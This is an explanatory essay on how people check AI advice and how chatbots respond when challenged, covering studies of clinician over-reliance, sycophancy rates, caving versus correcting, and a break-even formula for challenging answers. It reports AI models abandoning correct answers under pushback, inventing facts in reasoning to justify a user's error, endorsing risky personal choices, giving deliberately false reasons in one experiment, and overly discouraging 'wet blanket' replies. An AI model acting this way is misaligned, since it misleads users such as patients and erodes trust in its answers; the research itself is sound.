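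The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. Their own choices had helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and only about 14 of the others, because fewer of the others got the drug. To discover the mistake, she had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians didn't realise that either.

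### Knowing enough to object

Experience helped some of the radiologists reading mammograms, but even the most experienced misread more than half when the AI's suggestion was wrong. General expertise probably matters less than knowing the particular fact the AI got wrong. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers examined an AI's answers about work in their own fields. One noticed a sentence in which the AI treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible. A reader from outside the field could have reread it many times without seeing a problem.

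These researchers were there to evaluate the system, yet only one of the ten set out to check its citations. The others came across some incorrect citations but didn't check for them systematically. Their expertise helped them recognise an error only if they looked at the right part of the answer.

Knowledge can also lead people to reject good advice. Wolczynski cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors examining patients for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and ended up with the wrong diagnosis. Non-experts were more likely than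 experts to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right.

Clinicians resisted good advice far more often in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of an AI that showed a red alert when it classified something in a clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the alerts and rated the advice in 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the advice and partly followed another 57.3%. The panel judged their decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases. These clinicians had already recorded a view when the alert appeared, whereas many of the people answering film questions probably had none. Clinicians like these would catch more of an AI's errors but also reject more of its good advice.

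### Failures nobody mentions

Laboratory studies can count the planted errors that people miss, but in ordinary chats researchers have to judge what went wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, the collection that Huang used. The models marked 62,557 as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12%, the failure was plain from the conversation, and the rest were mixed. In one type of unflagged failure, which they call the confidence trap, the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

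The 79% overstates how often users fail to notice. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures went unflagged, but some of those users may have seen the mistake and left without mentioning it. The most common unflagged failure is an abrupt, unexplained ending, which could mean that the user gave up or already had what she wanted. On the other hand, the AI labellers can't have caught every error, and users may have missed the same ones.

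Those conversations date from 2023 and 2024. To see whether newer models have the same problem, Potts and Sudhof had four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the original requests. Failures fell substantially, but most of those that remained were still unflagged. We can learn little about today's users from the share that went unflagged, because the researchers used only single-message conversations, so no user could react to the new answers.

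### Can a routine question expose an error?

People who have noticed nothing wrong can still ask routine questions such as "Why this one?", and they may ask them more freely of an AI than of a person, as participants did in the experiment by Maier and colleagues. Making questions socially easier to ask could therefore help these people too, if the answers expose errors.

Routine checking can work very well when the checker already knows the facts. *For the record* cites research in which clinicians' review of notes produced by speech-recognition software cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians can compare these notes with what they said and did, whereas a patient asking about an unfamiliar drug has much less to compare the answer with.

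The AI's explanations might make up for some of that missing knowledge. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A user can easily check a chatbot's explanation of a sum line by line, but its explanation of why one antibiotic suits a patient better than another may add several claims that she can't judge.

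Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps doctors make the right diagnosis. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Any mistakes GPT-4 made were left in. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and the third step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The gains from the other two formats were small enough to be due to chance.

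Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't clearly support this. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% if they saw the brief output, and 80.0% if they saw the list. The AI also made mistakes on different cases in each format, and it was right slightly more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the brief output (80% against 75%). The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was right, but not when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

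The study by Liu and colleagues provides more direct evidence that noticing a problem and asking about it may not be enough. Nine participants in the survival task were in a group who paused over the AI's answers, asked follow-up questions and then accepted its errors. Their questions were often good. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant reported telling the AI why they disagreed, but said "it convinced me".

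Another participant, who relied less on the AI, asked it what conditions on the moon were like and how each item could be useful, then ranked the items without copying the AI's order. Questions like these give a user facts to reason from, whereas asking an AI to defend its ranking mostly produces more arguments for that ranking. Two accounts can't establish that one approach works better, though, and nobody in the study was randomly assigned to ask questions in a particular way.

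The researchers had also instructed the AI to give convincing but false reasons for its ranking. Otherwise, it might have admitted that matches are useless without oxygen, and asking about air would then have revealed the mistake.

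## What does an AI do when a user challenges it?

In the moon-survival task, the chatbot defended its mistakes because the researchers had told it to. Without such an instruction, a chatbot may respond to a user's challenge by correcting a mistake, but it may also abandon a correct answer. Recent models rarely abandon well-known facts. They change their answers more often on problems they can't solve, and most often on personal choices, where there may be no right answer. How often they correct themselves is less certain, because many researchers challenge only correct answers or argue only for wrong ones.

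### Caving and correcting

Suppose the patient with the sinus infection asks a chatbot whether amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, and it correctly says yes. She replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If the chatbot apologises and says the two drugs are unrelated, it has caved. Now suppose it had wrongly said no at first. If she sends the same reply and it apologises and says that amoxicillin is a penicillin, it has corrected itself. She gets an apology and a new answer in both cases.

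An AI's cave rate is the share of its correct answers that it changes to wrong ones after a challenge. Its correction rate is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects after a challenge.

Researchers have run tests like this since at least 2023, when Mrinank Sharma and colleagues challenged five AI assistants and found that they often gave up correct answers. Philippe Laban and colleagues tested ten models. According to a summary by Alnasser and colleagues, the models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Reversals could also turn wrong answers into right ones, so the 46% doesn't measure how often models gave up correct answers, but the fall in accuracy means they lost more right answers than they gained. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026)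 reports that chat models in these and similar early tests dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording.

An apology is weak evidence that an AI has changed its answer. In the 14 models that Alnasser and colleagues tested, 33% of replies to a challenge contained an apology. The models kept their original claim in 59% of those replies, only slightly less often than in replies without an apology (68%). A user who reads only the first line of a reply that apologizes but keeps the claim may think the AI has changed its answer. Stronger challenges drew more apologies, from 22.5% of replies after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones.

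### Facts, puzzles and personal choices

How readily a model gives way depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning mode switched off. Each conversation began with the question alone. A scripted user then pushed a particular answer three times, more firmly each time, with lines such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". If a question had a right answer, the user always pushed a wrong one.

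The table shows how often the models backed the user's position after the third push. It leaves out conversations where the model had backed that position from the start.

| Question | What the user pushed | Model backed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Well-established fact | A wrong answer | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle, one clue refutes the user | A wrong answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle, at least four clues needed to refute the user | A wrong answer | 29.7% |
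| Quantity that nobody knows | An exact figure | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | One side | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | The user's preference | 77.0% |

The logic puzzles give clues about a group of people, and a question might ask which pet the Dane owns. Suppose the user insists it's the dog. If a single clue rules that out, the model can check the answer almost at once. In the deeper questions, it has to combine at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues to check the answer. Each deep question was paired with an easy one about the same puzzle and clues, so longer or more confusing puzzles can't explain the gap between them.

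When the models needed 12 or 16 clues to refute the user, they adopted the wrong answer 48.0% of the time. The rate rose at different points for different models. GLM-5.2's rate rose from 13.2% at four clues to 66.7% at eight, while Claude Sonnet 5's stayed near zero through eight clues and rose to 29.7% at twelve.

The patient asking about amoxicillin would probably be safe with any of these models, because the drug's relation to penicillin is well established. Even on the clinical facts with a single right answer, no model adopted the user's wrong answer more than 5.8% of the time. She might be less safe asking which of three antibiotics best suits someone with her allergy, kidney trouble and other prescriptions. That question, like a deep puzzle, requires the chatbot to combine several facts before it can tell that she is wrong. This study did not test medical questions of that kind.

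The models differed widely on questions whose answers couldn't be checked. On contested policies, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in 51.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 never asserted the user's figure for an unknowable quantity, but Gemini 3 Flash did so 35.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to how well developers have trained each model to avoid making things up or taking sides. They suggest that models endorse the user's side so often on personal choices because no such training applies there. They didn't test these explanations by changing a model's training.

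The 77.0% is not an error rate, because a user may have made a good decision about her own life, and agreeing with her may be reasonable. But these choices concerned mental health and wellbeing, and some of the agreement is harder to defend. In 303 conversations, a model treated the situation as serious enough to offer crisis resources, and in 53 of them it also endorsed the user's choice.

### When the model can't work out the answer

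To test whether the models were conceding on puzzles they could solve, Yang and colleagues checked how often each model's first answer to the same puzzle, before any pressure, was right in other conversations. They called a puzzle solvable for a model if its first answer was right at least 80% of the time, and unsolvable if it was right at most 20%. The models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about solvable deep puzzles (11 of 310) and 35.5% of conversations about unsolvable ones (114 of 321).

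Most of the second group weren't caving in the sense defined above. A model that can't solve a puzzle has usually started with a wrong answer, which it then swaps for the user's wrong answer. The final answer is no worse, but the user now thinks the AI agrees with her. The 3.5% is closer to a true cave rate, and it's far lower than the 29.7% for deep puzzles as a whole.

If the models give in because they can't check the user's answer, more reasoning should help. The researchers reran two of the models at maximum reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before replying. Claude Sonnet 5 solved all of the deep puzzles on its first try, up from 69.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%, up from 24.4%. Neither model adopted the user's wrong answer on any deep puzzle, whereas without reasoning Sonnet had done so in 19.2% of conversations and Luna in 12.5%.

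The improvement for Claude Sonnet 5 is less certain than it looks from those figures, because some of its replies on 14 questions, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations, ran past the length limit and the researchers couldn't count them. Among conversations they could observe in both settings, its concessions fell by 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 16.7). Reasoning had mixed effects where there was nothing to solve. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed fewer personal choices with reasoning (25.2% instead of 44.2%), but GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed about 90% of them.

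In older models, step-by-step reasoning doesn't always prevent the AI from agreeing with a user's mistake. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a wrong suggestion into each question and compared direct answers with step-by-step ones. On questions that OpenAI's o3-mini otherwise got right, it followed the suggestion 5.5% of the time when answering directly and 1.3% when reasoning first. Reasoning first lowered the rate for most of the six models, but raised it from 8.1% to 17.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When reasoning led a model towards the user's answer, it sometimes contained miscalculations or invented facts that made the answer look justified. A user who asks an AI to show its reasoning may therefore get a plausible but wrong argument that supports her mistake.

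Not knowing the answer also doesn't explain every concession. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked ten models to judge each short moral story 21 times before challenging them. The models were much easier to sway on stories where their verdicts had been split. But on most stories they gave the same verdict all 21 times, and those stories accounted for about half of the total effect of a stated opinion on the three models it swayed most.

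### Why counting only caving misleads

Most of these studies measure how often a model changes its answer when a user wrongly challenges it. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on such a test, but it would also never correct its mistakes.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both rates on four small open models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The models first answered a multiple-choice question. Lee then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let them write a reply, and recorded their final answer. The replies could be either very short or fairly long. A token is a word or part of a word, so 96 tokens is a short paragraph, and 1,024 tokens is more than a page. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 general-knowledge and academic questions:

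| Room to reply | Right at first | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

Longer replies raised the model's cave rate, but they left it with more right answers overall. With short replies, the model lost about 55 right answers and gained 42, while with long replies it lost about 90 and gained 147. The short limit had mostly stopped it from finding its own mistakes. When Lee allowed 256 tokens, finished replies corrected 46.7% of wrong answers, compared with 19.3% for replies that the limit cut off.

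Lee also tried to stop the caving directly by adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered without reasoning. At one setting, Qwen3-4B's cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero, which would look like a complete success by the usual measure of sycophancy. But its correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy didn't change.

More room didn't always lead to a net gain, because the balance also depends on how often a model is right at first. OLMo-2 7B initially answered 76.6% of one set of science questions correctly and lost an estimated 1.2 percentage points after the challenge, though that loss could be due to chance.

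Some or all of the gains may have come from the chance to reason rather than from the challenge itself. The models had to give their first answer immediately, without any working, and could write several hundred words only after the challenge. A neutral request to think the question through might have worked just as well, but Lee didn't test one. A chatbot that already reasons before its first answer might gain much less from being challenged.

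Huang and Zhang replayed the same conversation with and without the user's pushback, changing nothing else. Six of their models had to follow a small program through many rounds of arithmetic and say whether the result passed a threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pushback itself prompted a useful recheck. Without it, the model showed its working in 15% of its second answers. Under four of the six civil challenges, it did so in 70% to 91%, and 85% to 94% of the replies that showed working reached the correct answer. After a mild objection, it was 65 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

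Claude Haiku 4.5 responded very differently to the same task. When it changed its answer, it usually showed no working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Both models would appear easily swayed in a test that counted only changed answers.

In another study, challenging a model halved its accuracy. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked small open models for short answers to trivia questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, got 119 of 200 questions right at first. After the user said "I think that's wrong", it gave up 71 of those right answers (about 60%) and corrected only 12 of its 81 wrong ones (about 15%), which left it with 60 right.

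Tran and Lee used different models, so their results needn't conflict. The type of question probably matters too. A model can find a calculation error by working through the problem again, but reasoning can't supply a missing fact, such as who painted a picture. Tran also asked for brief answers, which left little room to reconsider. A study that varied both question type and reply length could show which matters more.

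### Doubt, a rival answer, a source or an argument

A model usually changes its answer more often when a user names the answer she thinks is right than when she objects without offering an alternative. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user asserted a false claim.

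Yao and colleagues found a more worrying difference in small open models that answered with a single letter. When the user merely objected, the models were less likely to drop answers to which they had given a high probability. When the user named a wrong answer, this was largely no longer true of several models. OLMo-2 switched on all of its highest-probability answers, while Qwen2.5 7B switched on about a quarter of its highest-probability answers and nearly all of its lowest-probability ones. The user gave no reason for her answer, so her disagreement was the only new information the models had.

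Some models change their answers more when a user states a rival answer, and others when the user objects without giving one. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion than when the user didn't push back. After a mild objection that named no verdict, the increase was only 4.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was 2.9 points after the opinion and 15.2 after the objection. Across ten models, how easily a stated opinion moved a model barely predicted how easily an objection would. Insults moved the models less than civil objections did.

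Adding bad arguments or emotion to a wrong answer doesn't seem to make a model more likely to accept it. Yang and colleagues had their scripted user repeat the same wrong answer plainly, add a bad argument such as an appeal to popularity, or express joy or despair. The models backed the user 15.0% of the time after plain repetition, 12.9% after bad arguments and 13.2% after emotional appeals. Persistence didn't add much either. In 84% of the conversations that ended with the model on the user's side, the model already sided with the user after the first push.

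Studies disagree about whether citing an authority makes a model more likely to accept a user's claim. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 followed a wrong suggestion 32% of the time when it came from the user and 77% when it came from a Stanford professor, on questions it otherwise got right. But Yao and colleagues found that a user who insisted on an answer generally swayed small open models more than a professor did. Yang and colleagues included an appeal to authority among their bad arguments, which as a group were slightly less effective than plain repetition. In the first two studies, the suggestion came before the model had answered, so those studies don't show how well an appeal to authority works as a challenge.

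An AI may be less likely to cave when a user asks for evidence. The models that Alnasser and colleagues tested kept a claim more often when a user questioned its basis than after challenges in general, by 4.8 points for facts and 9.4 points for advice. These challenges included blunt remarks such as "That's baseless" as well as questions, so a polite request might have a different effect. Keeping advice is also good only if the advice was sound, which the researchers couldn't score. A user who wants a source may not get one, since 56% of replies across all types of challenge gave some reasoning but only 12% named any evidence.

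Telling a model that it isn't qualified, by contrast, made it 6.7 points less likely to stand by its advice. Models often responded to challenges over advice by referring the user to someone else. In health advice, 57% of replies deferred to an outside authority such as a doctor. A referral may be the most useful reply for the patient with the possible allergy, even though it would count as neither caving nor correcting.

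A user who already knows the right answer can often correct the model by stating it. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57 of its 81 wrong answers when it was simply told the right one, and none when it was asked to answer again. Telling it a wrong answer led it to abandon 77 of its 119 right answers.

Tran also gave four models a sentence from a reference document. When the sentence contained the right answer, the models corrected 67% to 76% of the mistakes that remained after an earlier request to answer again. When it didn't, they corrected at most 12% (16% under a different scoring method), and some abandoned many correct answers. A user who pastes in a paragraph from a leaflet may therefore help a great deal or do harm, depending on whether it contains the right answer. For example, a patient who half remembers that amoxicillin is related to penicillin would do well to mention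 it.

Models also abandon correct answers when they are shown an argument for a wrong one, even if nobody appears to disagree with them. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They then showed each argument to a model that had just answered correctly, noting only that the reasoning supported another choice. The share of correct answers that models dropped ranged from 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) to 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B), and was 23.4% for GPT-5.1.

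The length of an argument made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments succeeded 48.4% of the time and ten-sentence arguments 50.2%. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself, in an earlier session, raised the success rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Since no user had stated a view, a tendency to please people can't fully explain these results. The models, which again had their reasoning modes switched off, may be bad at judging fluent arguments. But the researchers tested only arguments for wrong answers, so we don't know whether the models would have found good arguments more convincing.

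### Where does sycophancy come from?

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies where a person, or a model used in place of a person, has marked the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one method of preference training.

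Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because raters may reward agreement as well as accuracy. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in preference data from Anthropic were more likely to prefer replies matching the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become excessively flattering. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that the evidence linking preference training to more sycophancy is mostly observational and often can't separate the effects of the ratings from those of the training method.

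*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had released a version from every stage of training. The study gave each version three tests of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

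One of the three tests challenged models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and measured how often the models caved. Preference training lowered that rate in two models, from 53.4% to 48.0% in SmolLM3 and from 50.9% to 45.1% in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3, it rose from 60.5% to 63.8%.

The researchers think that the examples used in supervised fine-tuning play a larger part, because the models are trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them as preference pairs. Human raters may still have contributed, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of those examples. A tendency to agree could have passed from the raters to the larger models, and from them to the small ones. The results may not hold for the much bigger models that most people use.

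Two other studies from late 2026 found that preference training isn't the only source of deference to users, but their results differ on how much of it is present before fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models already followed a claim in the question but mostly kept their own answers when a user objected. Caving to an objection appeared with supervised fine-tuning. By contrast, Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that their pretrained models gave up 59% to 78% of their correct answers, more than the finished models did.

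The two teams challenged the models in very different ways. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and took a single letter as the model's answer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues had another AI write four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the later ones with justifications and citations, and judged the model's free-form replies. Neither method is entirely satisfactory for testing a pretrained model, which hasn't yet learned to hold a conversation and often gives garbled replies.

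*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 versions of open models on moral stories. The versions come from 30 lineages, each following one model from pretraining to release. In most lineages, the models already gave way to users before fine-tuning. In OLMo 3 7B, the tendency more than doubled late in pretraining, when the developers added text written as instructions and responses. Later training raised the tendency in some lineages and lowered it in others.

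They also found that the later stages of training largely determine which questions a model gives way on. Two models built from the same pretrained model often gave way on different questions, even if they gave way about equally often overall. A hospital that finds one chatbot stands firm on drug allergies can't assume the same of another that gives way about as often overall.

Developers can reduce sycophancy, but doing so may have drawbacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A patient who gets a dismissive reply to a question about her allergy may not ask another.

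## When does freer challenging raise accuracy?

Whether challenging an AI more freely makes people more accurate depends on how often the AI is right to begin with, how it responds to challenges, and which answers people challenge. If an AI is usually right but changes its answers fairly easily when challenged, people who challenge it more can catch more of its errors and still end up with more wrong answers overall.

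### The break-even rule

Suppose a user challenges every answer and accepts whatever the AI says next. She gains whenever the AI corrects a wrong answer and loses whenever it abandons a right one. The gain is the share of answers that were wrong, multiplied by the correction rate. The loss is the share that were right, multiplied by the cave rate. Lee puts this into symbols, where *a* is the accuracy of the AI's first answers, *c* its correction rate and *k* its cave rate:

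change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Challenging everything helps if *a* is below c/(c + k), the break-even accuracy.

When Lee let Qwen3-4B write long replies, *c* was 0.432 and *k* was 0.136, so the break-even accuracy was about 76%. The model was right 66% of the time at first, and challenging every answer raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057). If an AI with the same two rates were right 95% of the time at first, challenging every answer would lower its accuracy by 10.8 points (0.05 × 0.432 − 0.95 × 0.136 = −0.108). It would abandon right answers at the same rate as Qwen3-4B, but it would have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

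Of the answers that switch between right and wrong, 62% change from wrong to right when the AI starts at 66% accuracy, but only 14% do when it starts at 95%.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same rule and points out that the requirement rises steeply with accuracy. The correction rate has to be more than three times the cave rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. An AI can't correct more than 100% of its errors, so if it is right 95% of the time and caves on more than one in 19 of its right answers, challenging everything it says must lower its accuracy.

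Reitich applies the rule to an older experiment by Jie Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems and then reviewed its own answers. Its score fell to 183. It had only nine errors to fix, and it must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers let it revise only its wrong answers, its score rose to 195.

Keeping right answers can matter more for accuracy than correcting wrong ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, asked 11 models the same questions twice. On one test of general and academic knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen-Max both started at about 84%. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 49.6% of its errors but gave up 11.6% of its right answers, so its accuracy fell by 2.0 points. Qwen-Max corrected only 11.6% of its errors but gave up just 0.8% of its right answers, so its accuracy rose by 1.2 points.

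As Lee found, lowering the cave rate tends to lower the correction rate too. When Yang and colleagues prompted a small Llama model to be confident, its average cave rate fell from 9.1% to 3.8%, but its correction rate also fell, from 29.3% to 14.6%. By Lee's rule, that raises the break-even accuracy only from about 76% to 79%. A prompt to look for errors raised both rates and lowered the break-even accuracy to about 60%.

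A persistent user may challenge the same answer several times. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the two rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards c/(c + k) with each round, wherever it started. With Lee's rates, that limit is 76%. An AI that starts at 95% would fall to 84% after one round and 80% after two, while one that starts at 66% would climb towards the limit. The theory's predictions closely matched how eight models behaved over five rounds, although the researchers repeated the question instead of objecting. A real user would probably stop once the AI agreed with her.

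### Challenging only some answers

Most users challenge only some of what an AI tells them. Let *h* be their hit rate on wrong answers and *f* their false-alarm rate on right ones. If they always adopt the AI's last answer, the rule becomes:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)hc − afk

This extension is an illustration, since no study seems to have measured all five quantities for the same users and AI. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses a formula of the same form for automated checkers that flag doubtful claims.

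With Lee's rates, challenging the AI that is right 95% of the time raises accuracy only if users challenge wrong answers at least about six times as often as right ones. If the AI were right 66% of the time, users could challenge right answers up to 1.6 times as often as wrong ones and still raise accuracy. Users in Huang's disputes objected to wrong answers only about 1.2 times as often as to right ones, so their challenges would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 80% of the time.

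Perfect selectivity would mean challenging every wrong answer and no right ones. With Lee's rates, this would raise accuracy by 14.7 points from a starting accuracy of 66%, and by 2.2 points from 95%. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) came close to testing this by telling five models whether their first answers were right, without revealing the correct ones. Accuracy was between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o) higher than when the models judged their own answers. The models still often failed to correct an answer they had been told was wrong.

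The same reasoning applies to a single doubt. A challenge helps, on average, if the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds k/(c + k). With Lee's rates, that threshold is 24%, so the patient who half remembers that amoxicillin is related to penicillin doesn't need to think the chatbot is probably wrong before challenging it. If the cave rate were only 1%, a 2% chance of error would be enough.

### What happens when speaking up gets easier

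Signal detection theory describes how people tell a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and it also fits a user deciding whether to challenge an AI advisor. Suppose every answer causes some degree of doubt. Wrong answers cause more doubt on average, but some right answers seem odd and some wrong ones seem sensible. The user challenges an answer when her doubt passes a threshold.

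Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how much more she doubts wrong answers than right ones, on average, measured in standard deviations. It depends on what she knows and how closely she reads. Fear of seeming difficult raises her threshold, because she waits until she is surer before challenging an answer. An AI that doesn't take offence lowers the threshold but doesn't change her sensitivity.

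Suppose a user has a d′ of 1 and her threshold falls from 1.5 to 0.5 standard deviations above the average doubt that right answers cause. Her hit rate rises from 0.31 to 0.69, and her false-alarm rate from 0.07 to 0.31. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, with a correction rate of 0.432 throughout.

| User | Wrong answers challenged | Right answers challenged | AI right 66%, caves 13.6% | AI right 95%, caves 13.6% | AI right 95%, caves 1% |
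|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 31% | 7% | +3.9 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Freer | 69% | 31% | +7.4 | −2.5 | +1.2 |
| Challenges everything | 100% | 100% | +5.7 | −10.8 | +1.2 |

With the less accurate AI, challenging more freely nearly doubles the benefit, although challenging everything loses some of that benefit. With the more accurate AI, which abandons 13.6% of its right answers when challenged, the freer user catches more than twice as many errors but still ends up worse off. If that AI abandons only 1% of its right answers, challenging more freely doubles the benefit.

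Each time challenging the AI becomes socially easier, the added challenges are weaker, because people voice their strongest doubts first. At a reluctant user's higher threshold, a doubt just strong enough to voice is 2.7 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. At the lower threshold, it is equally common among both. Out of 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time, the reluctant user challenges about 79, including 15 wrong answers. Lowering the threshold adds about 249 challenges, only 19 of them to wrong answers.

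Research on automated checking only partly supports the model's assumption that stronger doubts are better founded. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) replaced an AI model's answer to a mathematics problem only when enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. When the attempts were computer programs, requiring six matching results instead of five eliminated the harmful replacements and lost few of the helpful ones. But when a more accurate AI model made the attempts, the share of replacements that fixed an error fell from 84% with at least seven votes to 54% with all eight. The unanimous votes involved only five questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

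People's strongest doubts can mislead them. A patient who is convinced that amoxicillin is unrelated to penicillin will feel very sure of herself when she objects to a chatbot's correct warning, so raising the threshold for challenging it wouldn't stop her.

A d′ of 1 may also be too high. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right, which implies a d′ of only about 0.4. The AI was usually more accurate than the people it advised, and the paper concludes that they took too little of its advice. Encouraging them to reject more of it would probably have made their decisions worse.

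### Rates that don't stay fixed

The loss of 10.8 points assumes that an AI that is right 95% of the time caves as readily as one that is right 66% of the time, but the more accurate AI may cave less. On a set of science questions that was easier for Qwen3-4B, the model answered 85.9% correctly at first, and its cave rate was only 3.6% and its correction rate 49.6%. At those rates, challenging every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time would lower accuracy by 0.9 points. But high confidence didn't always prevent caving, since on the harder set of questions the model abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

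Correction rates may also fall as accuracy rises, because the errors that remain are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models that reviewed their own answers. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model, was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7% of its errors. The two weaker models corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. At the DeepSeek model's rates, challenging every answer raises accuracy only if the model abandons fewer than about 1.1% of its correct answers.

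Difficulty also matters because users probably have more doubts about hard questions, and an AI caves more readily on those. The right answers that people challenge could then be the ones it is most likely to abandon, and its average cave rate would understate the damage. On the other hand, an error obvious enough for a user to notice may be easy for the AI to fix once the user points it out. Average rates can therefore predict accuracy poorly. When Reitich used them to predict accuracy on arithmetic problems of a single difficulty level, the predictions were off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 points with rates specific to that level.

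### Weighing the reply, the harm and the time

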